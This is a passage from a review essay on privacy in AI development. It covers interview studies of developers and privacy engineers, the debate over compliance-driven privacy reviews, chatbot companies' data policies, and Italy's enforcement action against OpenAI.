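Chance could explain this result. Multiplying the unrounded W (0.0272) by the number of developers and by one less than the number of risks (0.0272 × 25 × 4) gives a chi-square value of 2.72 with 4 degrees of freedom, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.6. If all 25 developers had ranked the risks at random, they would have agreed at least this much about 60% of the time, so the data do not establish a shared order.

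The researchers also report that the 25 developers ranked the five risks in 23 different orders. This number is not remarkable, because five risks can be arranged in 120 ways, and 25 random rankings would also contain about 23 different orders on average.

The paper nevertheless describes misuse, data management and memorisation as a clear top three. The best evidence is that they received 21 of the 25 first places. But if developers chose at random, first places would be spread at least this unevenly about one time in six, so the top three is not firmly established either.

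A sample of 25 could easily miss weak agreement, since W would have had to reach about 0.09 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The question may also have caused some of the disagreement. The researchers asked which risk was "most urgent to address / most harmful", but a very harmful risk may not be urgent if good protection already exists. They also deliberately left open whether developers should think of users, other developers or businesses.

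The result is a reason for companies not to rely on a single developer to identify the main privacy risks, since the answer may depend largely on which developer they ask.

### Why the same risk came first and last

Seven interviewees ranked data management first and four ranked it last. Five developers thought it important because poor data handling leads to other risks, such as leaks from the finished model. A privacy engineer ranked it last, partly because they thought companies already know how to manage data well. The engineer also argued that what a model has learned can matter more than the stored data, because the model lasts longer.

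Several developers ranked a risk low because a solution already existed. This reasoning makes more sense for choosing what to research next than for deciding what to fix in a product, because a solution doesn't protect people until a team applies it.

Developers also ranked a risk lower if it was technically difficult to exploit. Five said that adversarial attacks were hard to carry out and uncommon, and one noted that "you need some skills to do that." Another had found that such attacks mattered for public systems but not much in more controlled settings. This reasoning was sensible in 2024, but it assumes that the necessary skills will stay rare. The AI agent that Lermen and colleagues tested has since made it cheap to identify the people behind forum accounts, which is a different kind of attack.

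Some developers considered accidental harm worse than deliberate harm. One reasoned that most people have good intentions, so companies should first deal with the risks that affect this majority. By that logic, memorisation should rank above adversarial attacks. However, four developers recognised that the two are hard to separate, because an attacker can extract what a model has memorised.

Recent incidents also influenced the rankings, and some developers cited one to explain why they had ranked a risk highly. This probably raised the ranking of misuse, since developers could easily give examples of it, such as political deepfakes and criminals who impersonate a relative. Many of their concerns about misuse, including propaganda and fake news, went well beyond privacy. The researchers acknowledge that the high rank of misuse may partly reflect general worries about AI.

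Memorisation is less likely to cause an incident that people remember. One developer pointed out that users usually cannot tell whether a model has leaked a fact or made it up. A company that tests for memorisation only after receiving complaints may therefore go a long time without testing, even if its model leaks.

The interviewers also asked how technical risks compared with legal and ethical ones. Three developers saw privacy mainly as a technical problem. Seven said that ethical thinking and decisions mattered more than technical risks because they guide the design of the technology. One doubted that technical means could solve problems that are essentially about people. Some developers may have felt that they ought to put ethics first when a researcher asked.

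### Knowing a protection and using it

After the interview, Klymenko and colleagues asked the developers whether they had never heard of each of the 19 protection techniques on the list, had heard of it, had considered using it or had used it. General awareness was high, but developers mostly reported using a few simple methods, mainly cleaning data and anonymising it. The table compares anonymisation with two more advanced privacy-enhancing technologies.

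| Protection | How it works | Developers who commented on it (of 25) | What they said |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymisation or pseudonymisation | Removes or replaces details that identify people | 6 | Common, but costly and easy to get wrong |
| Differential privacy | Adds random noise to limit the effect of any one person's data | 9 | Highly regarded, but hard to measure and can make results less useful |
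| Homomorphic encryption | Computes on data without decrypting them | 7 | Slow, expensive and of unclear use for AI models |

The counts show how many developers commented substantively on a technique, not how many had used it. Fewer developers commented on anonymisation than on the other two techniques, although it was the only one of the three in widespread use. Differential privacy was a popular subject, and one developer called it the "gold standard", but few could name a system that currently used it.

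The mathematics of differential privacy helps explain the difficulty. In its basic form, a training method meets the standard if adding or removing one person's data changes the probability of any possible result by a factor of at most e^ε, where e is about 2.718 and ε (epsilon) is a number the team chooses. If ε is 1, the factor is about 2.7. If ε is 8, it is almost 3,000, a much weaker guarantee. A smaller ε requires more noise, which usually makes the model less accurate. An engineer therefore has to decide how much accuracy to give up for privacy, which is partly a business decision. The developers mentioned this trade-off and the difficulty of measuring privacy.

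Lack of time was another obstacle. One developer thought that companies could deal with memorisation well if they chose to use techniques such as differential privacy and were "not in a hurry to push out models." On this view, companies lack the motivation to use protections that their developers are able to apply. Another developer said that good open-source software and extensive research had made differential privacy easier to adopt.

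Homomorphic encryption lets a company process customers' data without seeing them in readable form, but the calculations take far longer than on ordinary data. Four developers were unsure how the technique applied to AI models, and one said that it lacked standards. A team that knows about the technique but doesn't use it may have made a sound engineering decision.

Anonymisation can mean very different amounts of protection. Deleting names and phone numbers is easy, but making sure that nobody can identify the people in the data is much harder, and the GDPR still applies to data that a company has only pseudonymised. *Why Data Anonymization Has Not Taken Off* (2025) argues that anonymisation is hard to use on a large scale because companies usually need a separate solution for each case, whereas security tools such as firewalls are standard products. This does not contradict the developers,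 who probably meant the simpler kind when they called anonymisation common.

Seven developers considered removing personal details from data the most effective protection. This reduces what a model can memorise but does little to protect against inference. Other developers warned that it is harder than it seems when the data are unstructured or come from third parties.

Synthetic data, which software generates to resemble real data, drew the most comments, from 15 developers. Several said that companies commonly used it for training, including in sensitive fields such as medicine. Others objected that it is derived from real data, can still reveal their sensitive characteristics and offers no provable guarantee of privacy. A developer who reports using synthetic data may therefore have protected people's privacy poorly or not at all.

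The survey of familiarity has similar weaknesses. Some developers knew that training several different models can make a system more robust but had never thought of this as a privacy measure, yet they could truthfully say they had used it. Developers who knew about secret sharing, which splits data among several parties so that none holds the whole, could have said they didn't, because the researchers called it "functional secret sharing" and only one developer connected this term to an established technique.

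Developers may also have used protections they did not mention, because the researchers allowed them to withhold company details and work practices. People can be reluctant to discuss compliance in any case. *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do* (2026) reports interviews with 14 practitioners in the EU about data quality and regulation. The interviewers held informal conversations with most of them beforehand to build trust.

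The list of 19 protections was almost entirely technical. Three were classified as organisational, but these included secure hardware and aligning AI with human values. Only the third, managing training data, was organisational in the ordinary sense. Six developers brought up organisational measures themselves, such as training, guidelines and strong data governance. One said that the biggest improvement would be to "reduce the number of bad decisions that someone in an organization makes." Staff with the power to reject a project might do more for privacy than some of the listed techniques, but developers could not rate this option because it was not on the list.

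### What earlier questionnaires found

Klymenko and colleagues summarise a 2021 survey by Boenisch and colleagues, which found that machine learning practitioners had little awareness of security and privacy risks and knew less about methods for protecting privacy than about traditional security. In 2024, Prybylo and colleagues surveyed 198 members of software teams in several regions. Many were not fully familiar with concepts such as anonymisation, and relied on self-teaching and online forums.

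Klymenko and colleagues suggest that awareness of protections has increased since 2021. This is plausible, since language models brought the subject far more attention. However, the comparison cannot establish an increase because the 2021 survey and the 2024 interviews used different questions and different kinds of participants.

More than half of Prybylo and colleagues' respondents said they had used some privacy-enhancing technology, which seems to conflict with the low use reported in the interviews. The most likely explanation is that the two studies counted different things. A software developer who has masked customers' names in a database can say yes to a general question about privacy-enhancing technologies, but not to a specific one about training a model with differential privacy.

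### Why developers feel unready

The title of *We are not Future-ready* comes from a head of AI, who added, "We are just trying to save the day." A privacy engineer was more optimistic and thought that developers could reduce all the technological risks with some effort. The developers found risks hardest to handle when they could not predict or control them. They mentioned unpredictable prompts and users, models whose decisions nobody can explain, and the difficulty of detecting personal information.

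A team cannot predict everything that customers will type into a chatbot, and two developers favoured monitoring systems continuously after launch. This would need staff and money at a time when the team has usually moved on to the next feature.

Unclear legal requirements added to the problem. One developer, the head of a small company, wanted clear advice on "what is okay, what is not okay." The European Data Protection Board's Opinion 28/2024, published about four months after the interviews ended, has reduced some of this uncertainty, but its case-by-case approach would not have given this developer a simple list.

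After rules and guidance, developers most often wanted tools to detect risks and test protections (mentioned by 11) and better education (10). Six wanted more transparency, particularly from the companies that create AI systems, and five wanted technical and legal staff to work more closely together. One developer blamed many bad decisions on miscommunication between people from different backgrounds.

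When asked who was ultimately responsible for protecting privacy in AI, the developers mostly named others. Nine chose governments and regulators, eight chose AI providers, four chose users, and four chose academia. Product teams in other research also said that responsibility lay elsewhere, but these answers are weaker evidence because the question was about AI in general, and a developer can expect governments to take the lead while still working carefully on their own product.

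### Newer interviews about federated learning

Federated learning was one of the better-known techniques on the list, but few of the 25 developers had practical experience with it. It allows several hospitals, for example, to train a model together without patients' records leaving the hospital that holds them. Each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends only the changes in the model's parameters to a central server, which combines them and sends back the improved model. An attacker may still be able to infer something about patients from the changes.

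Organisational problems are a major reason for the slow adoption of federated learning. *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice* (Kuo, Yadav and Smith, 2025) reports on interviews between May and September 2025 with 21 people with expertise in using the technique across organisations. Interviewees often mentioned that potential users had not heard of it, and consistently described legal privacy requirements as a major obstacle. Projects most commonly failed when organisations had to agree on costs, privacy and what each would gain. One interviewee said that the main obstacles were "often organizational or contractual rather than technical."

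Kuo and colleagues compared the interviews with the 200 most-cited papers on federated learning. Researchers had concentrated on technical problems, such as sending less data between participants and the server, which few interviewees considered a major challenge. Ten of the 21 interviewees worked for organisations that supply federated learning systems, and only four for organisations that would use them. Suppliers may prefer to blame slow adoption on customers' lack of knowledge instead of their own products. But 11 interviewees were associated with systems already in production, so the findings do not come only from people whose projects had stalled.

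Even a skilled and willing hospital engineer cannot adopt federated learning alone. Other hospitals must agree to take part, lawyers must write contracts, and somebody must pay for the shared system.

A project in Austria plans to interview a wider range of people. Pustozerova's *Advancing Privacy in Federated Learning* describes doctoral research at the Technical University of Vienna on making federated learning systems both private and effective. A blog post by Pustozerova for the funding programme netidee, *Designing a study to ask AI practitioners about privacy risk* (2026), sets out plans to interview data protection officers, product managers and clinicians as well as engineers. Academic security researchers will take part only as a separate comparison group, if at all, because the study aims to check their assumptions against practice.

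Participants will first describe the threats they consider realistic in their own work. They will then discuss what makes a leak acceptable or unacceptable, such as how closely the leaked information matches the real data and how confident an attacker would need to be. This could reveal disagreements that a ranking would not show. For example, two people may both rank memorisation first, but only one would accept the leak of an approximate age.

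The project's interim report, netidee's *Advancing Privacy in Federated Learning* (2026), scheduled the interviews for June and July 2026, but they had not begun by 28 July. Pustozerova has postponed some experiments that measure privacy until after the interviews so that practitioners can influence which attacks the project tests.

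## Studies of privacy specialists: reviews, company culture and the limits of compliance

Engineers and product managers often leave privacy to specialists, who influence products mainly through privacy reviews. These reviews do change products, but specialists depend heavily on persuasion, and disputes they cannot settle tend to go to executives. Researchers disagree about whether this work protects users or mostly produces paperwork. Nearly all the evidence concerns software in general, and studies of AI teams have confirmed only some of the findings.

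### How a privacy review runs

People who have run privacy reviews describe them most clearly. USENIX's *Technical Privacy Review*, a slide deck from a 2023 privacy engineering conference, divides the process into four stages.

| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| Design | Product owners and engineers submit documents on what the product should do and how they will build it. Reviewers identify privacy risks and start a privacy impact assessment if the product needs one. |
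| Development | The team reports any changes that affect privacy. Staff test whether the product keeps its privacy commitments. |
| Launch | Testers try to break into the product before release. Staff update the impact assessment and sign it off. |
| Operation | Staff look for new risks through further break-in tests, automated scans and rewards for outsiders who report flaws. |

The company in the slides also used software that checked code for privacy problems during development. Within a month, the software had helped the company correct several code changes before they touched any user data.

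In *What does a privacy engineer do, anyway?*, Ted describes reviewing products for privacy as an engineer at Google. Ted read design documents, slide decks and sometimes code, and typically asked whether users would understand what happened to their data, whether the product collected more than it needed, and whether someone could use it to spy on a partner. Working out what could go wrong in a particular situation was usually harder than comparing the product with a checklist. Ted then helped the team correct any problems. Ted's later group, which specialised in anonymisation, let teams go ahead once it was comfortable with their solution.

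Suppose a team wants to train a chatbot on support tickets. At the design stage, the reviewer would ask which tickets the team needs and whether customers would expect this use. If the engineers later added older tickets, they would have to tell the reviewer. Before launch, someone should test what the model has memorised. But the tests in the slides mostly find security flaws, so a company could complete all four stages without checking for memorisation.

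A large company needs several groups of reviewers. Douglas (2019), in *How to run an engineering focused privacy review program*, recommends assigning some to particular products, such as maps or search, and others to problems that many products share, such as anonymisation. Douglas also tried checklists and stricter process management, but found that working directly with engineers was more effective. Because teams might treat the reviewers' approval as proof that a product was safe, reviewers had to state their assumptions and tell the team exactly what they had checked.

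### Who can stop a release

According to *Software Engineering at Google* (2017), any change visible to users needed approval from people outside the team that built it. The approvals covered privacy, legal, security, reliability and business requirements. An internal tool tracked them, and each product area could set its own list of required approvals. A privacy reviewer could therefore delay a launch by withholding approval, at least until someone more senior intervened.

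Douglas accepts that reviewers and product teams will sometimes fail to agree, and advises companies to decide in advance how to escalate these disputes. The outcome may depend on who hears the dispute, since an executive who has promised a launch date has a strong reason to side with the product team. A joint council like Mastercard's may be less one-sided.

Companies are still working on such arrangements. CIPL (2026), a think tank that companies help fund, published notes from a December 2025 event that recommend an escalation path to executive management, privacy leads in each business unit, and a clear distinction between people who set policy and people who carry it out. This is advice from practitioners, and the notes do not measure whether it works.

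One of the few descriptions of how much authority reviewers of AI products have is a Meta job advertisement, *Privacy Program Manager, AI Product*. The successful candidate would lead reviews with staff from legal, security, public policy and marketing, and "drive towards consensus-based" solutions. That sounds more like negotiating than holding a veto, although the advertisement may leave out powers that the reviewer has in practice.

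Timing also limits what reviewers can do. Jay Averitt of Microsoft told the podcast Shifting Privacy Left that a privacy specialist who first sees a product just before release might get one thing changed, but "can't really hold up a release." By then, other teams have planned around the date and any redesign is expensive.

Reviews sometimes delay a launch. Facebook's *Sharing Progress on Our Privacy Work* (2020) reports that the company postponed a grant programme for small businesses in Europe until it had confirmed the right safeguards for applicants' data. Facebook chose this example itself and does not identify who made the decision.

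Many design decisions never reach a privacy reviewer. All 16 interface designers and user researchers in the *PrivacyMotiv* (2025) study said they had never conducted a privacy review, although 11 had encountered privacy checks or concerns elsewhere in their work. Their teams reviewed designs often, some two or three times a week, but rarely discussed privacy in those reviews.

Meta has gone furthest in automating reviews. According to the technology news site TechRound, internal documents obtained by the broadcaster NPR describe a plan to automate up to 90% of privacy and integrity reviews. Previously, panels of reviewers examined each launch. Under the plan, an engineer fills in a form and immediately receives a decision from an AI model. Low-risk changes can reach users within hours, while people still review unusual projects.

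Protti (2026), Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for products, says in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review at Meta* that AI now finds the relevant legal requirements, fills in documents and flags possible problems, which makes reviews faster and more accurate. This may well be true for routine changes, but the accuracy of a review based on a form is limited by the accuracy of the engineer's answers.

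### What privacy engineers say about their work

*Defining Privacy Engineering as a Profession* (Samarin, Narla and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 27 people in the United States who considered themselves privacy engineers. The researchers found participants through LinkedIn and referrals, and interviewed each for about an hour between late 2023 and late 2024. Almost all participants worked in the technology sector, and half were at organisations with more than 100,000 employees. They had an average of 7.5 years' experience in privacy and worked in teams of about 20, roughly four times the median in ISACA's survey, so they are some of the best-resourced specialists in the profession.

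The researchers found no new themes in the last 15 of their 27 interviews, so they are unlikely to have missed a common experience within the group. But people tend to refer acquaintances who are like themselves, so a privacy engineer at a hospital or a small firm might describe a different job.

Almost all participants said the work required strong technical skills, such as understanding code and tracing data through a system. Most also turned legal rules into technical requirements, assessed risks and advised product teams. Nearly all stressed negotiation, and one described much of the job as "influencing" other people. *Privacy Engineers on the Front Line* (Yener, 2025) found a similar mix of technical, managerial and interpersonal skills in a survey of 28 privacy engineers and interviews with 18 practitioners.

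Employers differed on what a privacy engineer does. Some of Samarin and colleagues' participants wrote code and designed systems, while others mainly explained policy. Coworkers sometimes confused privacy engineers with security engineers. A product team that expects its privacy engineer to test a model may find that the engineer only gives advice.

The most important obstacle was a conflict of incentives. Participants had to argue for collecting less data, while product managers wanted to collect more and release features quickly. One called this "almost like a political struggle." Some said privacy received attention only after an incident or a regulator's inquiry. They also struggled to keep up with different privacy laws and turn them into instructions engineers could follow.

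A privacy engineer's department affected which arguments worked. Privacy engineers in legal departments could more easily appeal to regulation but had trouble getting technical changes made, while those in engineering departments could more easily influence a product's design but found it harder to get lawyers' approval. Moving privacy engineers between the two departments may therefore only replace one problem with the other.

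Employers mostly judged the work informally, through conversations, colleagues' opinions and the absence of incidents. The absence of incidents is a poor measure, because a year without a leak may reflect good work or luck. Douglas's program also asked product teams whether the reviewers had changed their product, which is a better measure because it would distinguish a useful review from one that only added a signature.

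Several participants had taken concerns directly to executives and said that this had influenced company policies and brought in more resources. Samarin and colleagues did not include a question about who could block a release. Their study shows that escalation can work, but not how often an executive sides with the privacy engineer when a launch is at stake. They also leave the connection between privacy engineering and machine learning to future research, so their findings apply to software in general.

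### Company culture in earlier studies

Researchers had shown before 2025 that skill alone does not explain how people handle privacy. They distinguished a company's culture, the values and assumptions that newcomers learn, from its climate, employees' shared sense of which behaviour the company expects and rewards. A company that says it values privacy may still have a poor privacy climate if it promotes only the people who release features quickly.

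In 2018, Hadar and colleagues published interviews with 27 software developers. They found that developers tended to see privacy narrowly, as protection against outsiders, and that a company's climate shaped this view. A developer who thinks this way will encrypt a customer database but may not ask whether the company should have collected the data.

For *Privacy Engineering in the Wild*, Iwaya, Babar and Rashid (2022) interviewed 30 practitioners from 29 companies in nine countries, mostly outside North America and Europe. They concluded that awareness of privacy had grown since earlier studies, including Hadar and colleagues', and that laws such as the GDPR had improved individual behaviour and company culture. But the studies had different participants, which may partly explain the apparent growth in awareness.

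In practice, the companies mostly handled privacy project by project, without a consistent method. Encryption was very common but other protections were less so, and most practitioners did not know the standards for privacy engineering. The climate for privacy was worse where managers knew little about it, gave it low priority or offered no incentive for training. Iwaya and colleagues therefore stress commitment from senior managers, because training engineers does not by itself change a company's priorities.

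In *Mapping Privacy Responsibilities in Agile Development*, Zhao, Wang and Zhao (2024) of the University of Maryland studied agile teams, which build software in short cycles and change their plans as they go. The researchers interviewed four product managers for about half an hour each. The two at larger organisations left privacy to central teams or systems, while the two at smaller ones felt responsible for it themselves but had no set procedure. One of the managers at a larger organisation used "security" and "privacy" interchangeably and would have sent privacy questions to the security team.

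The four interviews with managers show how short cycles can lead teams to neglect privacy. Teams prioritised the tasks with the nearest deadlines, and privacy often was not on the list. All four managers thought that teams should discuss it during planning, and one suggested treating it as a feature, with its own goals and tasks like any other part of the product. Four interviews are too few to establish a difference between large and small companies.

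Interviews with AI teams support some of these earlier findings, but leave others untested.

| Finding | Studies of software in general | Evidence from AI teams |
|---|---|---|
| Practitioners see privacy mainly as security | Hadar and colleagues | Supported: insecurity was the risk that AI practitioners raised most often |
| Product teams leave privacy to specialists | Zhao and colleagues | Supported: some AI practitioners and product managers did the same |
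| A company's climate affects privacy work | Hadar and colleagues, Iwaya and colleagues | Partly supported: AI practitioners blamed deadlines and promotion rules, but the interviews did not compare climates |
| A privacy engineer's department affects their influence | Samarin and colleagues | Not yet shown |

### The dispute over compliance

Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan, who study law and information, gave the most optimistic account of what privacy specialists can achieve. For *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011), they interviewed American chief privacy officers whom others in the profession considered leaders. They later extended the research to Germany, France, Spain and the United Kingdom. According to Samarin and colleagues, Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed 53 privacy officers. The pair told the blog TeachPrivacy that they had also interviewed engineers and other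 staff at the same firms, as well as regulators.

US privacy law was full of gaps, yet these officers often did more than it required. They saw privacy as a matter of customers' trust and expectations, of which notice and consent were only a small part. Bamberger and Mulligan attributed this partly to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, which had begun to act against companies over privacy. Laws that made companies disclose data breaches also helped, as did pressure from campaigners and the press.

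According to Waldman's (2018) summary of their findings in *Designing Without Privacy*, the most successful officers had direct access to the chief executive and the board, and spread responsibility across the company. Most said that senior executives in the business units were primarily responsible for privacy, and some companies placed trained privacy staff in those units to spot problems early.

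Bamberger and Mulligan did not think that more detailed rules would produce the same result. According to the publisher's summary of their 2015 book, *Privacy on the Ground*, companies in France and Spain tended towards compliance procedures instead of building privacy into everyday work. Privacy officers had the most power in Germany and the United States, whose laws differ greatly. An IAPP post about the research argues that the daily work needs "trusted insider status, not independence," and that a legal duty to appoint a privacy officer will probably not be enough on its own.

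This advice is hard to reconcile with the GDPR, which protects the data protection officer's independence. Germany's example suggests that the two can coexist, since it had long required many companies to appoint such an officer. A company could also divide the work between privacy engineers who help design products and an independent officer who checks them.

Waldman, also a law professor, wanted to know whether the privacy officers' ideas had reached the people who design products. Over 16 months in 2016 and 2017, he interviewed nearly 80 current and former technologists and 14 lawyers at private firms. The article draws on the technologists who had worked for high-tech companies. They mostly understood privacy either as telling users what would happen to their data or as security. Nine explicitly equated privacy with encryption. Many had never heard of a checklist or assessment that could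 help them consider privacy in a design. For eleven, the only discussion of privacy at work they remembered was when they joined the company.

At this stage Waldman argued, without rejecting Bamberger and Mulligan's account, that companies had not yet fully put the officers' ideas into practice. He blamed weak laws, isolated departments, vague ideas of privacy and design teams whose members were too alike. Each problem had a possible remedy, such as stronger regulation or closer contact between engineers and privacy staff.

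Waldman later became more pessimistic. *Privacy Law's False Promise* (Waldman, 2020) argues that companies change what privacy law means in practice. A law sets a broad duty, and companies respond with training, audits and written assessments. If regulators and courts treat these as evidence of compliance, a company can meet its legal duty without making its products less intrusive. Waldman interviewed engineers, privacy professionals and executives at firms that sell compliance products, and also used material such as product demonstrations and industry literature.

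Waldman's *Industry Unbound* (2021) develops this argument. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, he conducted 125 interviews over four years and sat in on product design meetings. In an interview with TeachPrivacy, Waldman said that privacy staff may care deeply about users but work within companies that "co-opt them." On his earlier view, a company could improve matters by placing more privacy staff in its product teams, but his later view implies that those staff would probably also end up serving the company's interests.

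Bamberger and Mulligan seem not to have published a direct reply to Waldman, but their research offers a partial answer. They studied leading companies, so poor practice elsewhere does not refute their findings. They also knew from their work in France and Spain that privacy work could turn into procedure. A critic quoted in Axios' *The privacy smokescreen* (2019) challenged Waldman directly, calling it "a false conclusion" to say that assessments don't work.

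The evidence on both sides has weaknesses. Leading privacy officers have good reason to describe their programmes favourably, and their companies were not chosen to be typical. Waldman's engineers may not have known about reviews that product managers handled for them. Even within one company, the answer can depend on whom a researcher asks. Former Google designers told Waldman that privacy there between 2010 and 2016 was mostly about compliance and security, while Ted, a reviewer at Google, wrote that compliance often wasn't the focus of a review.

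To settle the dispute, researchers would need review records from a broad sample of companies, not more interviews of the same kind. The records would have to show the original design, the reviewer's objections, the released product and who resolved any disagreement. If Bamberger and Mulligan are right, business units with their own privacy specialists should collect less data, or drop intrusive features more often, than similar units without them. If Waldman is right, units with specialists should produce more assessments but much the same products.

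The most useful tests of Waldman's argument would be cases where privacy conflicts with revenue. Facebook's delayed grant programme is a weak test, because Waldman could accept that companies make changes that cost them little. He would find it much harder to explain a review that stopped a profitable new way of targeting advertisements. It would also help to compare units over time in a company that introduced privacy specialists in some units a year before others.

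### The governance inversion hypothesis

Waldman argues that compliance can fail to protect people. Frimpong goes further with the governance inversion hypothesis, which holds that more regulation can reduce an organisation's control over its AI systems. The hypothesis is based on earlier research on organisations and has not yet been tested.

The hypothesis depends on a distinction between formal governance and actual control. Formal governance consists of visible arrangements such as committees, policies and job titles. Control is the ability to change an AI system, limit its use or stop it. Frimpong suggests four ways in which formal governance could grow while control shrinks.

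| Mechanism | How the organisation would lose control | What researchers could look for |
|---|---|---|
| Fragmented authority | Several departments each gain a say, but none can decide alone | Overlapping committees and uncertainty over who has a veto |
| Symbolic governance | New bodies make the organisation look responsible but cannot intervene | Ethics rules without enforcement and purely advisory roles |
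| External control | The organisation depends on suppliers' systems that it cannot inspect or change | Little access to models, training data or audits |
| Paralysis | Extra approvals and fear of liability slow down decisions | Long delays in responding to incidents |

Suppose a bank's chatbot starts revealing customers' addresses. The compliance department wants to turn it off, the lawyers want to establish liability first, the operations manager is worried about the call centre, and only the supplier can change the model. Each department is doing its job, but the addresses keep leaking. Frimpong expects such problems to be worst where AI is critical and complex, the organisation relies heavily on suppliers, and the people overseeing AI have no power to stop it.

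The mechanisms are plausible, but one of the paper's six propositions is close to circular. It predicts that governance inversion is more likely in organisations with extensive formal governance and little concentrated authority. But Frimpong would identify governance inversion partly by that same combination. A fair test would need to measure control separately, for example by how long an organisation takes to withdraw a faulty model.

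The hypothesis also does not distinguish between kinds of regulation. A rule that leads a company to create another committee may well spread authority among more people, while California's rule that a named person must approve each risk assessment seems more likely to concentrate it. Waldman's 2018 research is also some evidence against the hypothesis, since he found that companies that had faced strong regulatory intervention were better at building privacy into their designs.

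Researchers could use the AI Act to study whether regulation slows companies' decisions, because its duties for many high-risk systems begin in December 2027. They could measure how quickly companies stop a faulty system, and how many people must agree, before and after that date, then compare the change with that in similar companies outside the act's reach. They would need to start well before the deadline, since many companies will reorganise in advance. Simply comparing heavily and lightly regulated organisations would be misleading, because banks and hospitals, which face more rules than most companies, are also often larger and more complicated, which could slow their decisions anyway.

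## AI systems in use: company policies, incidents, enforcement and staff behaviour

Outsiders can read a company's privacy policy but cannot attend its privacy reviews. Serious failures sometimes lead to regulators' decisions, apologies and official documents. These records show fairly well what happened to people's data and when the company told anyone, but rarely which employee made the decision or whether a privacy specialist had objected. Organisations that use AI tools but do not develop them have a further difficulty, because staff can paste customers' details into a chatbot before anyone has decided whether to allow it.

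### What six chatbot developers tell their users

In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) analysed the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as they stood in May 2025. By some estimates, these companies together had nearly 90% of the US chatbot market. The researchers began with each company's main policy and followed its links to documents about the chatbot. They then opened an account with each chatbot and collected the policies shown during sign-up, in the chat window and in the settings.

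The team collected 28 documents, six of them from OpenAI, and labelled passages by hand. They drew their categories mainly from California's privacy law, took some from the GDPR, and added new ones for matters such as training data. A second team member checked each person's labels.

| Company | Trains on consumers' chats by default | Way to opt out | How long it keeps chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Probably (on-screen notice only) | Not specified | Indefinitely |
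| Anthropic | Yes, since a change in 2025 | Yes | Five years, or 30 days for users who opt out of training |
| Google | Yes | Unclear | 18 months unless the user changes it; three years for chats that staff have reviewed |
| Meta | Yes | Not specified | Indefinitely |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | For a limited period |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Indefinitely |

King and colleagues conclude that all six companies train on consumers' chats by default. The evidence is good for five of them but weaker for Amazon. Its privacy policy does not mention AI training, so the researchers relied on a notice in its Nova chatbot that Amazon might review and keep users' conversations to improve its services, "including AI models."

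The paper's summary table lists Google as offering a way to opt out, but according to the text Google, like Meta, offers no clear route. The table also lists only three companies as keeping chats indefinitely, while according to the text all six appear to keep some chats that long, mainly to investigate misuse or check quality. These could both be true if Anthropic, Google and Microsoft delete most chats but make exceptions. A user could not find out from the policies whether a particular conversation still existed.

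Deleting a chat may also come too late, because a model already trained on it can retain some of its content. Only Microsoft described removing names, phone numbers and other identifying details from chats before training, though other companies may do the same without mentioning it. Even with those details removed, a conversation can reveal more than any single detail in it. For example, someone who asks a chatbot about living with HIV may also explain how they became infected.

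People may also read the chats. Google and OpenAI warned users not to enter personal information they would not want a reviewer to see. King and colleagues cite journalists who spoke to contract workers reviewing chats for Meta. The workers routinely saw information that identified users, and the journalists identified at least one person from the chats they received.

The researchers also found that four of the six companies appeared to train on teenagers' chats. Google did so only if the teenager agreed. The researchers inferred that Amazon, Meta and OpenAI did so because their policies made no exception for teenagers.

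The companies typically excluded business customers' chats from training unless the customer agreed, whereas consumers had to find the setting and turn training off, if they could. The companies could therefore run a chatbot without training on its users' conversations, and chose to do so for paying organisations. That is a commercial decision, and teaching engineers more about privacy would not change it.

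Anthropic changed its policy while the paper was in preparation. Until September 2025 it trained on consumers' chats only if they had explicitly agreed, but in August it announced that it would train on them unless users opted out. In October Meta announced that it would use people's conversations with its AI to personalise their advertisements from December. Both companies gave themselves more freedom to use chats, but two changes do not establish a trend across the industry. Privacy policies change often, so the table describes policies in 2025 and may not match the settings that users find in December 2026.

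A policy is also weak evidence of what a company does. King and colleagues note that companies often say they "may" use data, which can mean anything from constant use to none. Policies do not record who chose a default or what the privacy staff thought of it. They can omit important practices, such as the use of third-party trackers, which Bekos and colleagues found on chatbot websites.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that breaks its own privacy policy. King and colleagues report that it had made three companies delete the personal data they had used for AI training and the resulting algorithms, but had not yet acted against a large language model developer over privacy. A developer that wrote a broad policy and followed it ran little risk of such enforcement.

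### Italy's case against OpenAI

On 20 March 2023, a fault in open-source software that OpenAI used exposed some ChatGPT users' data to other users. *Chat First, Worry Later* (Nirschl, Glas and colleagues, 2026), a study of ChatGPT at work, reports that the data included chat titles, names and banking details. OpenAI took the service offline and published an explanation a few days later.

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI at the end of March 2023 to stop processing the data of people in Italy. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there and restored it about four weeks later, after giving people more information and a way to object to the use of their data for training. The Garante continued its investigation, and in December 2024 it announced a €15 million fine and ordered OpenAI to run a six-month public information campaign.

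The Garante found that OpenAI had used personal data to train ChatGPT without first identifying a proper legal basis. It also found that OpenAI had not adequately informed people, had no system for checking users' ages and had not notified the Garante of the March breach. The GDPR normally gives a company 72 hours to report a personal data breach to the regulator.

Of the findings in the case, the one about the legal basis comes closest to showing what review took place. In the Garante's view, when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it had not settled whether it was allowed to use the data. Nobody may have asked the question, a lawyer may have asked it and lost the argument, or the company may have paid little attention to European law because it did not expect so many European users. The Garante held OpenAI responsible as a single body, which Bovens recognised as the simplest approach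 for a regulator, so it did not have to decide between these explanations.

OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and appealed. The Court of Rome suspended it in March 2025 and annulled it in March 2026. The annulment does not in itself show that the training was lawful, since a court can overturn a regulator's decision for procedural reasons.

The order to stop processing was therefore much more effective than the fine. It shut OpenAI out of an entire country, and the company changed its product within a month. The fine came 21 months after the breach and was later overturned. A product manager who remembers the case is more likely to worry about losing a market than about a fine that comes years after launch.

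### Shared ChatGPT conversations in search engines

ChatGPT users can share a conversation by creating a link to it. In 2025, OpenAI added a box that users could tick to make the shared conversation discoverable, which allowed search engines to list it. That July, journalists found thousands of these conversations in Google's results. Some contained intimate details, and a few contained enough information to identify the user.

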